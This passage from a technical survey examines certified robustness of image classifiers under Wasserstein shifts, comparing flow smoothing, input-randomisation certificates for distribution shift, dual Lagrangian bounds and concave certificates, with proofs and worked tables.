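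Using the ℓ∞ distance, which compares features by their largest single difference, avoids the obstacle. Three features are enough to reproduce W1 exactly on a 2 × 2 image. Larger images need many more features, and converting a Gaussian ℓ2 certificate for d features to ℓ∞ divides its radius by √d.

### Why flow smoothing is not blocked

The impossibility results apply to encoders that give each image one feature vector. Flow smoothing represents each image by a family of flows, and the W1 distance between two images is the smallest distance between a flow in one family and a flow in the other. The closest flow depends on the other image, and no choice of one flow per image gives the W1 distance for every pair.

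Naor and Schechtman's own encoder shows how much distortion can come from fixing one flow. It uses a Fourier transform to compute two features per pixel, and its distortion is at most a constant times log n. The features are the flow with the smallest sum of squares from the uniform image to the input image, on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Electric current spreads through a grid of equal resistors in the same way.

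On an ordinary 2 × 2 image, the flow that moves one unit of mass from the top-left pixel to the top-right would send ¾ directly and ¼ around the other three sides. Its L1 norm is ¾ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5, although the W1 distance is 1. Flow smoothing does not require a single fixed flow for each image, so it can use the direct flow, whose norm is 1.

Like flow smoothing, the latent-code experiment adds noise to a set of coordinates, turns them into an image with a fixed map, and takes a vote over a classifier's predictions. For such a method to certify a Wasserstein ball, every image in the ball must have coordinates close to those of the original. The map from flows to images meets this condition exactly, but a generator with fewer latent coordinates than pixels cannot.

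Learned features can still be used after the noise. If we add Gaussian noise to the flows and then apply an encoder, the proof by Xia and colleagues goes through unchanged. An image within Wasserstein distance ρ under the L2 ground distance is reachable by a flow of ℓ2 norm at most ρ, so the similarity of its averaged features to the original features is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ρ/σ) − 1

whenever this is positive. This certificate needs no bound on L. With σ = 0.01 and S = 0.95, the similarity would stay above 0.5 within a Wasserstein radius of 0.0097. Nobody appears to have measured S under flow noise, so whether a trained encoder would reach 0.95 is unknown.

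## Certificates for Wasserstein shifts of the whole data distribution

The Wasserstein distance can also compare two collections of images, by moving probability between images instead of brightness between pixels. Such a certificate gives a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy, or an upper bound on its average loss, for every collection within a stated distance of the original, but it doesn't guarantee anything about any single image.

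### Moving images instead of pixels

Let D be the distribution of labelled images on which we measured a classifier, and D̃ the distribution it meets later. A coupling matches images from D with images from D̃, much as a transport plan matches pixels. The distance between the two distributions is

W1(D, D̃) = min over couplings of the average of d(x, x̃),

where d is a chosen distance between two images. The cost of matching images with different labels is infinite, so a shift may alter images but not their labels. The distance d could be the ℓ2 distance, the size of a colour change or the pixel-level W1 itself.

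For a shift of the whole data distribution, the radius limits the average change per image. A radius of 0.1 allows a change of 0.1 to every image, or a change of 1 to a tenth of them and none to the rest. An attacker can therefore leave robust images alone and change only fragile ones.

Certificates for single images also bound accuracy when the whole distribution shifts. Suppose a share a of the images are classified correctly and have a certified radius of at least ρ. Changing the prediction for any of them requires a shift of at least ρ, so an average shift of ε can reduce this share by at most ε/ρ, and accuracy stays at or above a − ε/ρ. Flow smoothing certified half of the MNIST images to a radius of 0.0187 under the L1 ground distance, which guarantees about 45% accuracy at an average shift of 0.001. A bound on average accuracy does not give certificates for single images, because average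 accuracy can be high even if some images have no robustness.

### Randomising the input once

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound for the whole distribution directly. The classifier it studies makes one randomly altered copy of the input and returns the base classifier's answer for that copy. This takes only one run of the network per prediction, unlike randomized smoothing, but the same image may get a different answer each time.

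The proof has three steps:

1. Let h(x) be the probability that the answer for image x is correct. For two images with the same label, this probability can differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of random copies.
2. Choose a concave, increasing function ψ such that this total variation distance is at most ψ(d) for any two images a distance d apart.
3. Match the images of D and D̃ by the cheapest coupling. The two accuracies differ by at most the average of ψ(d). Because ψ is concave, this average is no larger than ψ of the average distance.

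For every distribution D̃ within distance ε of D, therefore,

accuracy on D̃ ≥ accuracy on D − ψ(ε).

An attacker can choose which images to perturb, but if the bound on lost accuracy is concave, concentrating the budget on a few images gains nothing over spreading it evenly. If the bound instead rose slowly at first and then steeply, the attacker could do better by concentrating the budget.

The random copies can be made by randomly transforming the image instead of adding noise to its pixels. For a colour shift, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to the powers θ_R, θ_G and θ_B, then rescale the image to make its largest value 1. Applying two shifts in turn is the same as applying one shift whose parameters are the sum of theirs, which is also true of flows. The distance between two images is the smallest ‖θ‖ that turns one into the other. A strong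 tint changes nearly every pixel, so its ℓ2 size is large, but it takes only three parameters to describe.

Certification requires only an estimate of the accuracy on randomised images from D. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, an estimate from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. Cohen and colleagues used that many samples to certify one image.

### How fast the Gaussian bound falls

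With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each parameter, the exact total variation distance between two sets of copies whose centres are d apart is

ψ(d) = erf(d/(2√2σ)) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1.

A classifier with 90% accuracy on randomised images from D then has the following guarantees.

| Average shift | Largest possible loss (percentage points) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 4.0 | 86.0% |
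| 0.5σ | 19.7 | 70.3% |
| σ | 38.3 | 51.7% |
| 2σ | 68.3 | 21.7% |
| 3σ | 86.6 | 3.4% |
| 3.29σ | 90.0 | 0% |

The bound guarantees nothing from about 3.3σ, but with ten equally common classes it stops being useful at 2.56σ. Beyond that point, it guarantees less than the 10% accuracy that random guessing achieves under any shift that leaves the labels unchanged.

The bound is also pessimistic about individual images. If one image has a 90% chance of a correct answer and moves by σ, the Gaussian argument behind Cohen and colleagues' radius guarantees 61%, compared with 52% from the distribution-level bound. The distribution-level bound is lower because it must hold for any mixture of easy and hard images with the same average accuracy, and for an attacker who chooses among them.

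### The same theorem for pixel mass

Kumar and colleagues do not apply their theorem to transport within images, but flow smoothing meets its conditions, with the pixel-level W1 as the distance between images. For Laplace noise on flows, a valid choice is

ψ(ε) = 1 − exp(−ε/(√2σ)) under the L1 ground distance.

For Laplace noise on pixels, the inequality behind the baseline certificate doubles the exponent. The theorem requires the base classifier's accuracy on noisy images, which Levine and Feizi measured on MNIST. Their figures give the guarantees below, ignoring sampling error.

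| σ | Flow noise, average shift 0.001 | Flow noise, average shift 0.01 | Pixel noise, average shift 0.001 | Pixel noise, average shift 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 84.8% | 22.3% | 72.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.01 | 88.1% | 44.3% | 76.1% | 13.6% |
| 0.02 | 76.2% | 49.9% | 60.3% | 16.4% |

At an average shift of 0.01, the best guarantee is 50% with flow noise and 16% with pixel noise, so flow smoothing beats the halved L1 bound at this level too. The shifts are still small. An average of 0.01 could mean moving one digit in a hundred sideways by one pixel and leaving the rest unchanged.

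### Comparing a guarantee with an undefended model

In *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, the published version of the same work, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) call their certificates non-vacuous on different grounds from Levine and Feizi. They compare the randomised classifier's certified accuracy with the measured accuracy of an undefended classifier under a shift of the same size.

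The comparison is sound because the undefended model's measured accuracy under one particular shift is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, while the certificate is a lower limit on the randomised model's. If the certificate is higher than the measured accuracy, the randomised model is more robust in the worst case. The test shifts for colour, hue, and brightness and saturation were random rather than adversarial, so an attacker could have lowered the undefended model's accuracy further.

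Kumar and colleagues plot the undefended accuracies as curves and write that the certified accuracy "often outperforms the undefended model". The numbers they state for the certificates on CIFAR-10 are these:

| Transformation | Random copies | Certified accuracy or largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hue rotation | Uniform over the full circle | 87.9% for every shift |
| Colour shift | One channel at random, the other two set to zero | 87.1% for every shift |
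| Colour shift | Gaussian, σ = 10 | Loss of at most 4.0 points at distance 1 |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform between 0 and 12 | Loss of at most 8.3 points at distance 1 |

The last two losses follow from the formulas for ψ and the noise levels in the plotted comparison. A distance of 1 in colour could mean doubling the red channel before rescaling. Noise with σ = 10 typically changes the ratio between two channels by a factor of thousands, so the network's input is usually little more than one channel. CIFAR-10 objects are apparently still recognisable from such images.

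The first two guarantees do not depend on the size of the shift. Rotating a hue by a uniformly random angle gives the same distribution whatever the original hue, so ψ is zero. A simpler alternative is to give the network only saturation and brightness, which makes its accuracy the same under every hue rotation without any randomness or theorem. Dividing each colour channel by its own maximum cancels every colour shift of the kind defined above and keeps all three channels. Subtracting the average brightness and saturation and then rescaling both together cancels the third transformation.

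These preprocessing steps are the natural counterpart of the halved L1 radius, since they give a guarantee with almost no extra work. The undefended-model test does not include them, so a certificate can pass it because the undefended network is fragile, even if a simple change to the input would have given a stronger guarantee. Beating a trivial bound shows that a proof improves on a simpler proof, but not that the resulting classifier is more robust than an ordinary one.

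Choosing the shift is also difficult. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a synthetic example simple enough to work out by hand. Its two equally common classes follow standard normal distributions in the plane, centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The best classifier checks which side of the vertical axis a point is on. The table compares this classifier with a version that first adds Gaussian noise with σ = 2.

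| Classifier | Accuracy, no shift | Every point moves right by 1 | Worst shift with an average of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.7% | 92.0% | 32.4% |
| Randomised, σ = 2 | 81.4% | 79.1% | At least 61.7% |

Both shifts have a Wasserstein size of 1. The certificate fails the test under the uniform shift, because the certified 61.7% is far below the undefended model's 92.0%. It passes easily under the worst shift, which moves the points nearest the boundary just across it and leaves the others unchanged. Randomisation helps here because a point just across the boundary still has almost an even chance of a correct answer.

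Kumar and colleagues also ran an adversarial version on CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 distance between images. They attacked an undefended network, kept only the alterations below a size threshold, left the other images unchanged, and varied the threshold. This approximates the best use of an average budget. They report that certified accuracy was much higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack. But the undefended network is a weak baseline, since small ℓ2 changes are known to fool such networks.

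For hue, brightness and colour, they also plot a more demanding comparison with a network trained on the same kind of random transformations but not randomised at test time. The certified accuracy stayed reasonably close to that network's measured accuracy for small shifts, and for hue the two nearly coincided. This suggests that the certificates lose little at small shifts, although random shifts do not show how low the trained network's accuracy could go.

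The theorem bounds the difference between two accuracies, so it can also bound accuracy on clean data using accuracy on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues use this against "unlearnable" datasets, whose publisher alters each image slightly so that a model trained on them does well on other altered images but badly on clean ones. If the alterations are small on average, a randomised model's accuracy on altered validation images gives a lower bound on its clean accuracy. In their experiments the two accuracies were similar, but the noise used to randomise the model reduced both substantially.

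### A certificate from the price of a shift

An older approach leaves the classifier deterministic. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bound the average loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. Suppose that an attacker may change each input but pays γ per unit of transport cost c. For an input z₀, the attacker's best result is

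φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of [ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀)],

where ℓ(z) is the loss at z. Any shift within budget ρ then satisfies

average loss after the shift ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ over the original data.

The proof matches each altered input z with its original z₀. By definition, ℓ(z) is at most φ_γ(z₀) + γc(z, z₀), and the average of c(z, z₀) is at most ρ. The average loss on the altered inputs is therefore at most the average of φ_γ(z₀) plus γρ, for every γ ≥ 0. By the duality theorem, the best choice of γ in principle makes this bound equal to the true worst-case loss.

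Computing φ_γ is the hard part because it requires finding the global maximum of a function of the network. Sinha and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for ReLU networks. They instead use smooth activation functions and set the penalty γ high enough that the transport cost term outweighs any upward curvature of the loss. The function then has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find.

A large penalty γ makes the certificate loose for large shifts. Suppose ρ bounds the mean squared distance moved, and the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit distance. The argument then works only if γ ≥ L/2, so the bound is at least the original loss plus Lρ/2. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.1, the certificate is vacuous once √ρ, the typical distance moved, reaches √(1.8/L), and possibly sooner. This threshold is 0.95 for L = 2 and 0.095 for L = 200. Provable values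 of L for deep networks can be very large.

On synthetic data and MNIST, Sinha and colleagues found that the certificate nearly matched the worst-case test loss around the level of robustness reached in training. But they left the sampling-error term out of their plots, and they warn that it may make the full bound too large for security-critical use. At their MNIST setting, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images, so gradient ascent may have missed the maximum for the other 2%.

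They also give a version for a fixed test set, which needs no sampling term but covers only shifts of those test images. Either version implies a bound on the error rate, because a wrong answer has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the certified loss divided by 0.69, so a certified loss above 0.69 guarantees nothing about accuracy.

### How quickly the dual certificate fails

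In the synthetic example above, Weber and colleagues moved every point by the same vector and compared three upper bounds on the loss. One was the dual certificate, and another multiplied the size of the shift by the network's Lipschitz constant. The third, their own, uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions overlap and ranges from 0 to 1. The networks were tiny, starting from two hidden layers of four and two neurons, and used smooth activations so that the dual certificate would apply.

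All three bounds approached the true loss as the shift shrank to zero. The dual certificate "quickly becomes vacuous" as the shift grows. Both the dual certificate and the Lipschitz bound became looser for wider or deeper networks, but the Hellinger bound hardly changed because it depends only on the mean and variance of the loss on the original data. That also lets it scale to ImageNet and large networks.

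Part of the Wasserstein certificate's apparent looseness is warranted. For a single translation, each bound has to cover every distribution in its own ball, and the balls differ. The Wasserstein ball around this example contains the shift that leaves the undefended classifier with 32% accuracy, so no sound Wasserstein certificate for that classifier can guarantee more than 32% over that ball.

The Hellinger bound is not tight for the translation either. When every point moves by 1, the Hellinger distance is 0.34, and Weber and colleagues' formula guarantees 64% accuracy for the best classifier, whose actual accuracy is 92%. The bound also guarantees nothing when two collections have no images in common, because their Hellinger distance is then 1 however similar the images are. Applying a faint tint to every photograph in a fixed collection could be enough to remove all overlap. Kumar and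 colleagues make the same objection to all such overlap measures.

### Concave certificates

A Lipschitz certificate adds the same amount to the bound for every extra unit of shift, even after the loss has stopped growing. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces this linear bound with a concave curve. Let Δ(z, t) be the largest increase in loss within distance t of a data point z. The curve is the lowest concave function of t that lies on or above the maximum of Δ(z, t) over all data points. By the same averaging argument that Kumar and colleagues use, the curve's value at ε bounds the increase in average loss under any W1 shift of size ε.

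The result does not require the loss to be differentiable or Lipschitz. It is also a true upper bound, unlike estimates from the average gradient, which hold only in the limit of small shifts and can be too low.

Taking the maximum over data points can make the bound loose. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, 99 of them with a true robust radius of 1 and one with a radius of 0.01. At an average shift of 0.001, an attacker can lower accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. The concave curve allows a loss of 10 points, because it is computed as if every image had a radius of 0.01.

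Computing Δ exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network, so Chu bounds each layer with its own concave curve and combines the curves. For a single sigmoid unit, which maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, the curve is tanh(t/4), while the Lipschitz bound is t/4.

| Change in input t | Lipschitz bound | Concave bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.99 |

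The improvement is negligible for small changes and large once the unit saturates. ReLU and linear layers do not saturate, so their curves are the same straight lines as before. For a typical ReLU image classifier, any improvement from the layer-by-layer method can therefore come only from the few other operations, such as normalisation layers or the final softmax.

Chu tested the certificate on a small tanh network that predicts travel times to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 points on the road map. It was tighter than the Lipschitz certificate throughout the tested range of shifts, up to 0.001. A second experiment used MNIST but measured the gap between training and test accuracy, so it gives no certified accuracy to compare with those from randomisation.
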